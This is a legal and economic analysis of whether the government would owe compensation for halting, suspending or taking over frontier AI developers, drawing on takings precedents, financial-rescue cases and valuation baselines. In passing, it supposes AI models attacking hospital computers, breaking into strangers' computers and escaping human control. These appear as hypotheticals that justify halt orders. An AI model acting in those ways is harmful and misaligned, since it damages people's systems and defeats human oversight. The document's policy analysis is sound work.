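The danger must be real and immediate, however. In 2013 the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in takings suits against the United States, revived a claim by TrinCo, a company whose timber the Forest Service had deliberately burned while fighting a wildfire. The court held that fighting a fire did not automatically excuse the government from paying, and that the government would have to show that an actual emergency made the burning necessary.

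An order to shut down a model that was attacking hospital computers would probably meet that standard, but an order blocking a model's release because it might turn out to be dangerous probably would not. A halt could also start as an emergency measure and continue after the danger had passed, as the AI Kill Switch Act would allow.

The government could also argue that nobody has a right to use property in a dangerous way. In 1887 the Supreme Court rejected a claim by Kansas brewers whose business the state had outlawed. It held that a state does not commit a taking when it bans uses of property that its legislature has validly declared harmful to health, morals or safety.

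Lucas limited this defense. When a rule destroys all of the property's value, the government must show that the use was already unlawful, for example as a nuisance, and not just that the legislature considers it harmful. In the case of the 12.5 acres, the court held that the permit denial went beyond what nuisance law allowed. Running a model that breaks into strangers' computers might well be a nuisance, but training a more capable model in a secure data center would be much harder to call one, even if the long-term risk were greater.

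### Orders that turn out to be unlawful

A developer that thinks a halt order is illegal would normally ask a court to cancel it. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in Central Eureka that an injunction, not compensation, is the ordinary remedy for arbitrary government action. An injunction would allow the model to be used again, but it would not repay the revenue lost during the halt.

The gold mine owners sought compensation, arguing that the order was arbitrary. They won in the lower court in *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States*. Chief Judge Jones dissented, though he agreed with the owners that the statute did not authorize the government to close the mines. But the order also banned the mines from using critical materials, which was lawful, and Jones thought this ban alone would have shut them down.

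For a long time, courts tended to treat a takings claim as an admission that the government had acted lawfully. A more recent case about evictions is more favorable to claimants. In 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped landlords across the country from evicting many tenants who had not paid rent. The Supreme Court blocked the measure in August 2021, finding that the agency had almost certainly exceeded its authority. Landlords then sought compensation.

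In Darby Development v. United States, decided in August 2024, the Federal Circuit allowed landlords' takings claim to proceed. It held that officials who act in good faith and within their normal duties can commit a taking even if they misjudge their legal powers. It also held that forcing landlords to keep housing nonpaying tenants could be a physical taking. Another appeals court had rejected a similar claim against Los Angeles. The Supreme Court declined to review that case in June 2025, although Justices Thomas and Gorsuch wanted to resolve the disagreement between the appeals courts.

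Darby would help a developer if officials stretched an old statute to stop its model. They might well do so, since Mark and Scher conclude that a licensing system for AI would need new authority from Congress. If a court struck down an order after six months, the developer could still claim compensation for those months. But it would have to show a taking, which would be harder for it than for a landlord under the CDC order, because the landlord had unwanted occupants in the building and a halted developer keeps exclusive possession of its chips and weights.

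### The Barnwell nuclear plant

The closest precedent for halting a dangerous technology concerns a plant in Barnwell, South Carolina, that Allied-General Nuclear Services built to reprocess spent fuel from nuclear reactors. Reprocessing separates out uranium and plutonium that can go into new fuel, but foreign governments or terrorists could also use the plutonium to make bombs.

Allied-General received a construction permit in December 1970 but needed a second license before it could operate. In 1971 regulators let it continue building "at their own risk" while they reviewed the environmental effects. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reprocessing plant. In April 1977 President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely, and later that year regulators ended most of the related licensing proceedings. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981. The company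 did not try to revive its application and sued for $500 million.

In *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States* (1987), trial judge Yannello rejected the company's claim for compensation. Allied-General had invested under an existing licensing system that required regulators to consider national security. Yannello accepted, for the purpose of the ruling, that the government had given up domestic reprocessing as a "bargaining chip" in negotiations to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but this did not change the result. The same reasoning could apply if the United States halted its AI developers to secure an agreement with China.

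The Federal Circuit also ruled against the company in February 1988. The U.S. Department of Justice's brief in *Allied-General Nuclear Services, et al., Petitioners v. United States of America* (1988) sets out the court's two independent grounds. The court held that nobody has a protected right to use property in a way that endangers the public, and it treated the spread of nuclear weapons as such a danger. It also held that the company had built the plant knowing that regulators might refuse the operating license, even for reasons nobody had foreseen.

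Allied-General argued that officials had encouraged it to build. The court replied that encouragement is not a promise and that the government had neither guaranteed a license nor signed a contract. AI companies could expect the same answer if they cited years of official support for data centers.

The ruling is less helpful to the government today than it first appears. The Supreme Court decided Lucas four years later, so a general appeal to public safety would no longer defeat a claim of total loss. The licensing ground has survived, but it applies only if a license was required when the company invested. Allied-General never had a right to operate its plant, whereas frontier developers have been free to train and run their models, subject only to general laws such as export controls.

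A supplier lost a companion case, the Federal Circuit's *NL Industries, Inc., Plaintiff-appellant, v. the United States, Defendant-appellee* (1988). It had built a costly fleet of equipment to carry spent fuel to Barnwell, and the equipment became useless when the plant could not open. The supplier lost because the government had acted against Allied-General, and losing a customer is not a taking. A cloud provider that built a data center for a halted developer would face the same objection.

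Congress's nuclear legislation had already distinguished closing a facility from seizing it. The Justice Department noted that the Atomic Energy Act requires just compensation if the government occupies or operates a private nuclear facility. The drafters of an AI statute could copy that clause for takeovers, but it would not cover a company that the government only ordered to stop.

### How a standby statute would weaken later claims

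Congress could put AI developers in much the same position as Allied-General by passing a halt statute before they make their next investments. In a 1961 case about a reactor near Detroit, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that under nuclear licensing, a company got a construction permit and built its plant before asking for permission to run it. The Court warned that a company with only a construction permit might lose everything it spent. Congress had heard the same warning from witnesses and adopted the system anyway.

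A standby statute would affect the second Penn Central factor, the owner's reasonable expectations. In *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) similarly argues that applying disclosure rules to models already released could make a takings claim stronger than it would be if companies had known about the rules in advance. Money invested before the statute would therefore have better protection than money invested afterward. Frontier developers replace and expand their hardware so quickly that, within a few years, most of their capital might have been invested after the statute passed.

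A company can have notice of regulation even if no statute addresses the exact danger. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Atlas Corp. v. United States* (1990) describes a ruling against uranium producers that had started work before anyone recognized the long-term health hazards of their waste. Congress later required them to stabilize the waste as a condition of their licenses, and the court held that this requirement was not a taking.

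Developers already have some notice that they may be regulated. Hattingh argues that it is unreasonable to assume a young industry will stay unregulated. The June 2026 suspension, the bills in Congress and the developers' own warnings about their technology make that argument much stronger. If a company's share prospectus lists a government shutdown among the risks, government lawyers will quote it in court.

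But a standby statute could not remove every claim. In Palazzolo v. Rhode Island (2001), the Supreme Court held that buying property after a restriction takes effect does not automatically prevent the new owner from challenging it. The raisin growers in Horne won even though they had known about the program before they planted. A statute announcing in advance that the government could seize model weights without payment would probably fail for the same reason.

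A standby statute can also include compensation, which would make it easier to defend. Musser explains that the court in Philip Morris struck down the whole Massachusetts law because it gave companies no way to claim payment. In Monsanto, by contrast, the Supreme Court accepted a system that sent disputes over payment to arbitration first. A halt statute with a claims process would give judges less reason to block an urgent order, since they could let it stand and settle payment later.

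### How strong each claim would be

A developer would usually have a very weak constitutional claim to compensation if the government blocked the release of its model. It would still own the model, could sell its older ones and might get approval later. The claim would be close to hopeless if Congress had already made approval a condition of release when the company trained the model. It would be stronger if there were no such law and the block were long, particularly if the developer had spent billions of dollars on the model and could not use it internally either.

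A temporary suspension is nearly as hard to challenge. The gold mines stayed closed for almost three years without compensation. The June 2026 suspension was far shorter and left most of Anthropic's business running. A developer would have its strongest claim if the government indefinitely suspended its only important product, with no clear emergency and no earlier statute. Even then, the government would probably have the stronger case.

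The outcome of a permanent order is harder to predict. If the order stopped only new training, the company would keep its existing models, and its chips would still have other uses. A court would therefore apply Penn Central, and the government would probably win. An order that permanently banned the company from running any model could make the weights worthless. The developer would then have its strongest claim without a seizure, although it would have to overcome the passage in Lucas about personal property. The government would also argue that the chips and buildings still had value, so the company as a whole had not lost everything.

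A takeover gives the owners a strong claim to compensation, because officials would control the company's property, as they did when the government seized the coal mines. The government could contest the claim if the company had agreed to the takeover or was already failing. Most of the argument might then be about what the owners would have had without the takeover, as in the litigation over the 2008 rescue of the insurer AIG.

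Lenders' rights would follow the same pattern. A lender with a claim on the chips has its own property interest. In Armstrong v. United States (1960), suppliers had legal claims on unfinished boats that the government took over, and the Supreme Court held that making those claims unenforceable was a taking. But if a halt only reduced the chips' resale value, the lender would still have its collateral and would probably get nothing from the government. Unsecured creditors and customers would have the same problem as the company that built the fuel transporters for Barnwell.

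The right to compensation has little to do with who suffers most. A brief takeover might be a taking even if it costs owners almost nothing, while a permanent ban could ruin them without being one. This also gives officials a financial reason to order a company to stop when taking control of it might be safer, for example because someone needs to guard the model weights.

### The dispute over Senator Sanders's plan

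In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in *The New York Times* that the federal government take 50% of the stock of the major AI companies. His plan clearly raises the question of whether the government must pay for a takeover, though it would not halt any developer.

Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge, including books, art, journalism and computer code, and used most of it without permission or payment, so the public should share in the wealth. He also wants the public to have some control over a technology that a few billionaires now direct. He calls the measure a "one-time 50 percent tax".

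*Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, replies that stock is private property and that seizing half of it is plainly a taking. The post argues that calling the seizure a tax makes no difference, since the government could otherwise take half of anyone's house in the same way. It also argues that almost all productive work builds on earlier knowledge, and that people whose work AI companies used illegally should sue for damages, because giving the stock to the government would not compensate them.

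Sanders's best legal argument is that his plan is a tax, because the Supreme Court has said that taxes are not takings. But a tax normally leaves the owner free to decide how to raise the money. Sanders wants the shares themselves, partly for the control that comes with them, which makes his plan look much more like the raisin program in Horne. The blog post makes the stronger constitutional argument. A cash tax on the companies' profits would be much safer legally, though it would give the government no shareholder votes. The claim about collective knowledge is a serious argument for such a tax, but it does not show that the government owns the stock.

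The government can also acquire stakes by negotiation. According to the same post, the Trump administration used pressure and subsidies to obtain shares in companies such as Intel, an approach less obviously unconstitutional than confiscation. A halt order would give officials great bargaining power, because a developer losing revenue every day might hand over shares to get the order lifted. A halt statute could prevent this by listing the conditions officials may attach to lifting an order and excluding stock transfers.

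## Choosing the comparison for the guarantee

The OLA can use Chapter 7 as its baseline because the OLA deals with companies that are already failing, and for them Chapter 7 is a reasonable guess at what would have happened if the government had stayed out. Under the U.S. Code, the OLA's purpose is to liquidate "failing financial companies" and make their creditors and shareholders bear the losses. When the receiver tries to recover payments that favored some creditors just before a takeover, the Code also presumes that the company was insolvent for the previous 90 days.

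A frontier developer might be solvent until the halt order arrives. Without the order nobody would have liquidated it, so its Chapter 7 value is a poor measure of what its investors and lenders lost. The drafters of a halt statute could choose among four baselines:

- Chapter 7 with the halt in force: what claimants would receive if a trustee sold the assets while the order applied
- Chapter 7 with the business still lawful: what they would receive from the same sale if the order did not exist
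- market value: what their claims and shares were worth just before the order
- money invested: what they actually put into the company

The hypothetical developer from the first section, which owes $20 billion and is worth $50 billion as a going concern, shows how far apart these are. Liquidating it under a halt would raise $14 billion. Suppose that liquidating it while its models were still lawful would raise $28 billion, and that its shareholders had put in $12 billion. If the guarantee covered shareholders, which the OLA's does not, it would promise these amounts in billions of dollars:

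| Baseline | Creditors | Shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 7, halt in force | 14 | 0 |
| Chapter 7, business lawful | 20 | 8 |
| Market value | 20 | 30 |
| Money invested | 20 | 12 |

### Chapter 7 with the halt in force

Under this baseline, claimants could seek a top-up payment if the receiver overspent or favored someone else, but they would bear their full share of the fall in the company's value caused by the halt. This choice would most benefit whoever funds the guarantee. Lenders with good collateral would recover something, and shareholders would usually get nothing.

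Officials could lower the guaranteed amount by widening the order. If they banned one model, a trustee could still sell the company's other models. If they banned all of them and stopped other developers from training too, even the chips would be hard to sell, so the government would owe less as its order did more damage. Officials could also issue the order and wait until the company ran out of cash to appoint a receiver, when there would be less to sell.

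If a halt looked likely, creditors would compete to be repaid first. An unsecured lender, for example, might demand collateral for its existing loan. Under the OLA, the receiver can generally cancel such a deal if the company made it while insolvent in the 90 days before the takeover. But a lender might be able to keep the collateral by proving that the developer was solvent until the halt. A halt statute would need a version of this rule that did not depend on insolvency.

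### Chapter 7 with the business still lawful

Here the imagined trustee sells the model weights, chips and contracts to buyers who may lawfully use them. Creditors gain most, because selling off a lawful frontier developer would probably raise enough to repay them. Shareholders would then get whatever remained, but they would lose the extra value that comes from keeping the company's staff and customers together. In the example, they would receive $8 billion for a stake worth $30 billion.

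The statute would have to describe the imagined buyer carefully. A buyer who knew everything officials knew about the model might offer very little, while one who knew nothing would offer too much. Few companies have the hardware and staff to run a frontier model, so the imagined auction might have only two or three bidders, all of them rivals. Experts for the two sides could easily reach very different prices.

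Investors could exploit this baseline by lending money that they would otherwise have put into shares. A fund that bought $1 billion of debt convertible into shares could convert it and share in the profits if the developer did well, or claim as a creditor if the government halted the developer. Lenders with this protection would also have little reason to ask how the developer tests its models.

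### Market value just before the order

Courts define just compensation as fair market value. Miceli and Segerson (2007), in *Private Property, Public Use, and Just Compensation*, call this a practical compromise. An owner might have refused to sell at the market price, but nobody can observe the lowest price the owner would have accepted. In a halt, using fair market value would favor shareholders, because a frontier developer's market value largely reflects expected future profits.

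Both sides could manipulate the price. A private company that expected a halt could sell a few shares to a friendly investor at an inflated valuation. Officials could drive the price down by publicly threatening the company for weeks before acting. Using an average price over several months, ending before the first public news of a possible halt, would limit both kinds of manipulation.

The market price of something unique can be hard to define. After President Kennedy's assassination, the government kept Lee Harvey Oswald's possessions as evidence and had to compensate his widow. As Miceli and Segerson recount, a trial court awarded $3,000, based on the price of similar items. An appeals court raised this to more than $17,000 because the connection with the crime had made Oswald's items more valuable. A court valuing a halted model would have to decide whether to use the price of comparable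 models or to include the value of the unusual capabilities that alarmed the government.

A promise to pay market value also raises the market value. Suppose investors see an 80% chance that a developer will be worth $50 billion and a 20% chance that a halt will leave it worth $14 billion. Without a guarantee, and ignoring any extra discount for risk, they would value it at:

0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 14 = $42.8 billion

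If the government promises to pay the price just before the halt, call it P, the calculation becomes:

P = 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × P

The solution is P = $50 billion. Investors would value the company as though a halt could never happen, and the government would owe $7.2 billion more than the company was worth before the promise.

### Money actually invested

Refunding invested money avoids most arguments about future profits. It favors recent investors, who paid high prices, over founders and employees, who mostly contributed work. Shareholders would also lose their gains, so an early fund that paid $100 million for a stake now worth $5 billion would get back only $100 million.

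Investors have asked courts for something similar. In Castle v. United States, investors in a savings institution said that the government had broken a contract. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* disputed whether they could recover their capital, since nobody had obliged them to invest it.

The easiest way to abuse a refund would be a circular deal, in which an investor's money comes back to it as revenue. Suppose a cloud provider invests $5 billion in a developer, which spends it all on renting that provider's computers. After a halt, the provider could claim $5 billion as an investor although it had already received $5 billion as a supplier. The statute would have to subtract that revenue from each investor's refund, or at least the profit on it.

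A refund could also rescue the shareholders of a failing company. If they had put $12 billion into a developer now worth $3 billion, they would get far more from a halt than from selling their shares, and they might do little to avoid one. Capping the refund at market value would remove that incentive but bring back the valuation disputes that the refund was supposed to avoid. The statute would also have to deal with shares that had changed hands. An investor who bought stock from an employee, for example, would have paid the employee rather than the company.

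### The circularity problem

If the comparison includes the halt, claimants would get only the scrap value left by the halt, which is $14 billion in the example. An ordinary liquidation would have paid them that much without a guarantee. Excluding the halt means someone has to pay for a business that officials judged too dangerous to run, at an extra cost of $14 billion under the second baseline or $36 billion at market value.

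Drafters who copied the OLA would leave the halt in the comparison, perhaps without noticing, because the OLA removes only the FDIC's receivership. The halt order that destroys the value and the later appointment of a receiver could be separate acts by different agencies, in which case the order would remain in the comparison. To remove it, the statute would have to refer expressly to a company that had never received a halt order.

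A baseline can leave out the order and still account for the model's danger. Suppose the developer would be worth $50 billion if its model were harmless, but the model is likely to cause $30 billion of damage for which the company would be liable. Even without an order, the company would be worth only $20 billion, just enough to cover its debts. Shareholders would therefore receive nothing under this baseline. They would receive full compensation if the model turned out to be harmless and officials had made a mistake.

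This solution works less well for the largest dangers. A company facing $500 billion of damages would go bankrupt after paying a small part of them, so investors would ignore the rest and its market price would be too high. The statute could subtract all the expected harm, whoever would have suffered it. But then a court or agency would have to estimate how much harm the halt prevented, which is much the same question officials faced when they issued the order.

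### The AIG shareholders

In several cases about financial rescues, US courts have had to consider what would have happened if the government had not stepped in. The largest concerned the insurer AIG. On September 12, 2008, AIG told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that it urgently needed $13 billion to $18 billion. Over the weekend the figure grew to more than $75 billion. The Federal Reserve approved a loan of $85 billion at 12% interest and demanded 79.9% of the company's stock in return. Starr International, a large shareholder controlled by AIG's former chief executive, sued on behalf of other shareholders.

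In *Starr International Company, Inc v. USA* (2015), Judge Thomas Wheeler of the U.S. Court of Federal Claims held that the Federal Reserve had no legal power to demand AIG stock in exchange for its rescue loan. He still awarded the shareholders nothing, because he compared the 20% of the surviving company they held after the rescue with what they would have had if the government had done nothing. In that case, he concluded, AIG would have filed for bankruptcy that week and their shares would have become worthless.

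If the court had instead compared the deal with the same loan without the demand for stock, the shareholders' loss would have been a stake valued in the case at between $23 billion and $35.4 billion. The valuations differed partly because they used share prices from different dates. AIG's own valuation used $2.05, for September 16, while Starr's expert used $3.31, from September 24, two days after AIG signed the loan agreement. By then the share price reflected the rescue, which the court wanted to exclude from the comparison.

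Wheeler wrote that common sense suggested returning the $22.7 billion the government had made by selling the stock, but the law measures compensation by the owner's loss, even when the government profits. He recognized that this rule had a serious drawback, because the government could often ignore the limits on its emergency lending powers, knowing it would never have to pay damages.

On appeal, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held in *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (2017) that the claims about the stock belonged to AIG, not to its shareholders, and set aside the finding that the government had acted illegally. It did not decide whether zero was the right amount. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*.

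Wheeler's question would usually help the owners of a halted developer, because a solvent company would have carried on without government action. The comparison would then be close to market value. The question would help owners much less if the developer was losing money and depended on new investment, since the government would argue that the funding was about to run out. AIG's board also refused to bring the company's claims. A developer's board might do the same while negotiating with officials to lift an order, so a halt statute should specify whether shareholders can claim for themselves.

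### The car dealers

General Motors and Chrysler went through bankruptcy in 2009 with government financing. Officials thought the companies had too many dealers and pressed them to cut the number faster. Dealers who lost their franchises sued the government, arguing that it had forced the manufacturers to drop them.

In *A & D Auto Sales, Inc. v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit let the case continue. It held that the franchise agreements were property, and that the government might owe compensation if it had coerced the manufacturers. But the dealers had to show that their franchises would have been worth something without the government's action, because they had lost nothing if the manufacturers would have collapsed anyway.

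The Chrysler dealers lost after a five-week trial. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, filed in the Supreme Court in November 2021, recounts the findings. Chrysler had ended 789 franchise agreements. The trial court found that without the rescue, Chrysler would have liquidated under Chapter 7, and a trustee would have ended all of them. The dealers would have been worse off, because they would also have lost their supply of parts and their warranty work.

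The dealers said they had been making a profit until the day their franchises ended. The government replied that the dealers had not separated the profits that depended on a franchise from other profits, such as those on used cars. The dealers' case also assumed that the government would have continued to honor Chrysler's warranties if the company had been liquidated. The appeals court was not persuaded and ruled against the dealers in December 2020. It did not decide whether the government had coerced Chrysler.

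In their comparison, the dealers could not remove only the part of the government's policy that hurt them and keep the parts that helped. A developer that relied on federal loans or contracts could face the same difficulty if the government halted it and withdrew that support at the same time.

But part of the 2014 decision would help a halted developer's suppliers. In deciding whether the government had coerced the manufacturers, the trial court was to consider whether the government had helped create the economic conditions behind the pressure. A credit crisis and a recession had bankrupted Chrysler, but if a halt order bankrupted a solvent developer, the government could hardly argue that the developer would have failed anyway.

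### The Golden Pacific bank

In June 1985, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, inspected Golden Pacific National Bank in New York without warning. The bank had issued yellow certificates of deposit that it treated as customers' investments and kept off its books. The comptroller decided that the certificates were ordinary deposits, which the bank had to back with assets, and doubted that the bank had enough. Rumors of the investigation started a run. The comptroller then declared the bank insolvent and put it into FDIC receivership.

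In *Golden Pacific Bancorp v. United States* (1994), the bank's owner claimed compensation, arguing that the bank had been solvent. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that someone who invests in an industry as heavily regulated as banking cannot expect compensation when officials use their legal power to close a bank. It never compared the bank's value with and without the closure. If the comptroller had made a mistake, the owner might have had a claim under the constitutional right to due process, but that right does not by itself entitle anyone to money.

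This is the worst of the three precedents for developers. If Congress had already put the industry under close supervision, a solvent developer that officials halted by mistake might get no compensation, so a fair statute would need its own remedy for mistaken halts. But banking has been supervised for much longer than AI, and a court might not extend the reasoning to a new industry with one recent statute.

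The case also shows why the valuation date matters. News of the investigation had started the run before the comptroller closed the bank. Customers and lenders might similarly abandon an AI developer as soon as they heard that officials were considering a halt, and a valuation on the day of the order would exclude the resulting loss.

In a later suit over the same bank, Judge Marrero described the owner's further complaint that the FDIC had chosen the most expensive way to liquidate the bank. A Chapter 7 baseline should assume a competent sale at reasonable cost. Otherwise a receiver could excuse its waste by claiming that a trustee would have wasted as much.

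### Whether compensation causes overinvestment

These cases concern what a claimant can prove it lost, while economists have mostly studied how a promise of compensation changes people's behavior in advance. Miceli and Segerson explain that economists also see no real difference between seizing property and restricting its use, since both impose a cost on the owner for the public's benefit. An economist would therefore reject the legal distinction that makes the government much more likely to owe compensation for a takeover than for a stop order.

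*The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984) argued that full compensation leads owners to invest too much in property that the government may take. This is an example of moral hazard, the tendency of people to take more risk when someone else bears the loss. If the decision to take the land does not depend on how the owner uses it, paying no compensation is efficient.

Suppose a developer can spend $4 billion on a new model that would earn $5 billion if the government allows it and nothing if the government halts it. The chance of a halt is 25%. With no compensation, the expected earnings are $3.75 billion, so the developer should not build the model. If the government promises market value, the developer receives $5 billion either way and goes ahead. If it promises a refund of the money invested, the expected receipts are 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 4 = $4.75 billion, and the developer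 still goes ahead. Both promises lead the developer to spend $4 billion on a model with expected earnings of only $3.75 billion.

A fixed payment would avoid this problem. If the developer would receive the same $1 billion after a halt whether or not it had built the model, the payment would not affect its decision to build. But a fixed sum would bear little relation to anyone's actual loss, so it could not serve as a no-worse-off guarantee.

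The conclusion changes if the owner can influence the government's decision, as an AI developer can. Blume and colleagues found that in this case neither full compensation nor zero compensation is efficient in general. A developer that expected compensation might take less care to make its model safe, while one that expected none might rush its model into hospitals and banks so that officials would hesitate to switch it off.

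Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, disputes the overinvestment result. In that model, landowners invest the efficient amount whatever the compensation rule, but they also authorize how much land the government acquires. AI investors do not decide when to halt a model, so the original warning about overinvestment seems to fit them better.

Compensation also affects officials' incentives. Blume and colleagues allowed for a "fiscal illusion", in which the government considers costs to its own budget but overlooks those it imposes on others. Extra compensation may then be necessary to stop it from taking too much. An official who can halt a model at no cost to the government might do so to prevent $1 billion of expected harm, even if the halt destroys $36 billion of value.

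But paying in full could produce the opposite mistake. If a halt would remove a 5% chance of a $2 trillion disaster, its expected benefit is $100 billion, well above its $36 billion cost. An agency that had to find $36 billion in its budget, and would get no credit for a disaster that never happened, might still decide to wait. This danger deserves more weight in AI than in land disputes, because an advanced model could do far more harm than leaving a road unbuilt. It is a strong argument against making the agency that issues the order pay market value.

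### Leaving the risk to private insurance

Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, compared the risk of a change in government policy with other business risks, which governments normally leave to the market. A company can insure against fire, and its shareholders can protect themselves by owning shares in many companies. Kaplow saw no general reason to treat the risk of a new law differently. In *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action*, he later used a formal model to conclude that government relief is inefficient even when private insurance also creates moral hazard. Relief, including compensation and gradual phase-ins, shields people from some of the consequences of their choices.

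If a developer knows its model may be halted, buying insurance would give it a reason to take care, because an insurer would want to inspect its safety testing and would charge a higher premium for a more dangerous model. A government guarantee with no premium would give the developer no such reason.

The necessary insurance may not exist. Insurers would have little data for setting premiums, because there are few frontier developers and there have been hardly any halts, and an industry-wide order would produce enormous claims at once. Developers would also know more than insurers about how likely their models were to alarm the government. Those with the most dangerous models would be the most eager to buy cover, which could make premiums too high for everyone else.

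Kaplow's argument is therefore strongest for large investors, who can spread their money across many industries without buying insurance. It is weaker for an employee with most of her savings in the developer's stock, or a small supplier with one big customer. A statute could leave the risk with shareholders and guarantee only claimants who had little chance to spread it.

A halt also differs from a fire in that its risk may depend on who will pay for the damage. An official may be readier to order a halt if someone else bears the cost. Private insurance would spread the owners' losses without making the official consider them, so a system that relied on it would need another check on careless halts, such as quick judicial review.

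### The cost of demoralized owners

Frank Michelman, a Harvard legal scholar, put more weight on how people react when the government ruins them without paying. In a 1967 *Harvard Law Review* article, he called the resulting harm "demoralization costs". These include the distress of the owners and their sympathizers, and the future production that society loses because investors become afraid. He compared them with settlement costs, the time and resources it takes to decide and pay claims. He argued that the government should pay if settlement costs are lower than demoralization costs, and that a measure should not go ahead if each of these costs is greater than its benefit.

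Suppose deciding claims after a halt would cost $1 billion, and refusing to pay would deter investors from projects with a net benefit of $5 billion. Michelman's test would favor payment. The compensation itself does not count as a cost here, because it only transfers money from one group to another.

A developer that had received clear warning would have less reason to feel betrayed. Michelman thought people find a loss especially hard to accept when a majority seems to have imposed it on them deliberately. An order against one unpopular company would therefore demoralize investors more than one that applied the same published test to every developer. Officials could weaken the case for compensation by explaining their reasons and treating rivals alike. The government did neither very well when it suspended Anthropic's models in June 2026.

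Frightening investors may not always be harmful. If Congress wants companies to stop racing toward more dangerous models, it may welcome less investment in them. The stronger concern is that investors who saw the government ruin a careful developer without paying might also avoid safer projects, such as medical software or safety tools, because they could not predict which projects officials would halt.

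### Payment that depends on who acted efficiently

Blume and colleagues worried mainly about owners who invest too much, while the fiscal illusion concerns officials who regulate too much. In their 1994 article *Regulatory Takings*, Thomas Miceli and Kathleen Segerson proposed two rules meant to give both owners and officials the right incentives. Each rule resembles negligence law, in which payment depends on whether someone behaved reasonably.

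Under one rule, the government pays in full if its restriction was inefficient, meaning it cost owners more than it saved everyone else, and nothing otherwise. An official who had to pay for bad decisions would issue only justified orders. The developer would then expect no compensation for a justified halt, so it would consider that risk before spending the money.

It is hard to prove whether a halt was justified, because if it succeeds, the disaster never happens. A court could sometimes test the evidence. For example, independent experts could have checked Anthropic's claim that weaker models could reproduce the demonstration that led to the June suspension. A prediction that a new model would escape human control within a year would be far harder to judge, and a court might be unfair to officials who had acted sensibly on the information they had.

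Under the alternative rule, the government compensates a developer only if its investment was efficient when it made it, given the chance of a halt. In the earlier example, the developer that spent $4 billion to gain an expected $3.75 billion would receive nothing. This removes the reward for overinvestment while protecting companies that took sensible risks.

A court could not reliably judge whether each investment was efficient, but it could check whether the developer had met published safety standards, reported known dangers and followed the terms of any license. These questions concern documents and past conduct, so they would be easier to answer than questions about a disaster that did not happen. But a careful company could still overinvest. The rule would also give officials less reason to hesitate before halting a careless developer, even when its model was harmless.

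A halt statute could choose between the first two baselines based on the developer's conduct. Claimants would receive what Chapter 7 would have paid with the business still lawful if the developer had followed the rules, but only the Chapter 7 value with the halt in force if it had hidden a danger. The lower amount would be harsh on lenders, who do not run the company. But they can demand safety audits as a condition of a loan, and would have a much stronger reason to do so if their guarantee depended on the results. Employees and customers cannot negotiate such terms, so the statute could give them the higher amount in either case.

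## Valuing and deciding claims

Once Congress has chosen a comparison baseline, someone has to work out what the guarantee is worth to each claimant. After a halt, the job would have seven steps:

1. Fix the date on which to value the company.
2. Appoint a valuer who is independent of the agency that ordered the halt.
3. State in law what the valuer must assume, such as whether the halt applies and how long a sale would take.
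4. Value the assets and share the imagined proceeds among the claimants in order of rank.
5. Decide how much the company actually owed each claimant.
6. Pay any claimant who received less than the guaranteed amount.
7. Let claimants appeal to a court.

A single valuation of the company can serve every claimant, but someone has to check each supplier's unpaid bills separately. The OLA gives the FDIC both tasks, so the FDIC would have to judge whether its own work as receiver had left creditors worse off. EU law requires an outside valuer to make that judgment.

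Because officials have never used the OLA, the best evidence on how such valuations turn out comes from four European banks.

| Bank | Comparison | Result | Years in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Rock (UK) | Insolvency without any public support | Nothing for shareholders | 2008–2012 |
| Banco Popular (Spain) | Liquidation over 18 months to 7 years | Nothing for shareholders or junior bondholders | 2017–2023 |
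| SNS Reaal (Netherlands) | Bankruptcy with a slow sale of assets | About €805 million plus interest, mostly for bondholders | 2013–2023 |
| Credit Suisse (Switzerland) | None | A court revoked the bond write-off, and an appeal is pending | since 2023 |

### Northern Rock's shareholders

Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, ran short of cash in September 2007 and survived on loans from the Bank of England. In February 2008 Parliament passed a law that let the Treasury nationalize it. The law provided for compensating shareholders, but it required the independent valuer to assume that the government had withdrawn all its support and would provide no more. A Treasury order also required the valuer to treat the bank as insolvent and unable to continue in business.

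These assumptions made a valuation of zero almost certain, because the bank could not have repaid its emergency loans on demand. In 2010 the valuer concluded that the shares, which had last traded at about 90 pence, had been worth nothing.

The shareholders argued that the bank had more assets than debts and was only short of cash, a problem that central banks exist to solve. In 2009, English courts rejected their challenge to the assumptions, and the European Court of Human Rights did the same in 2012. The judges accepted that the government had lent to the bank to protect the financial system and did not owe the shareholders any value its loans had created.

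An AI statute with similar wording could be much less fair. Northern Rock depended on public money, whereas a developer might only sell its services to federal agencies. If the valuer had to ignore all government support, officials might argue that these sales counted as support. The British law made an exception for ordinary Bank of England lending on its usual terms, and an AI statute would need a similar exception for services sold to the government at normal prices.

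### Banco Popular's imagined liquidation

In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, wiped out Banco Popular's shareholders and junior bondholders and had the bank sold to Santander for €1. EU law entitles owners and creditors to do no worse than they would have in an ordinary insolvency. To check whether they had, the board used the accounting firm Deloitte, which it had hired two weeks before the sale.

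Deloitte had to ignore any extraordinary public support and could use only facts that existed and were reasonably knowable on the day of the decision. It modelled a liquidator selling the assets over 18 months, three years or seven years, with a best and a worst case for each period. The Single Resolution Board (2020) set out the results in its final decision. The bank's books showed assets of €126.3 billion, but the liquidator would have raised only €95.1 billion to €104.1 billion. Shareholders and junior bondholders would have received nothing in any of the six cases, and ordinary unsecured creditors would have lost between 13% and 54% of their money.

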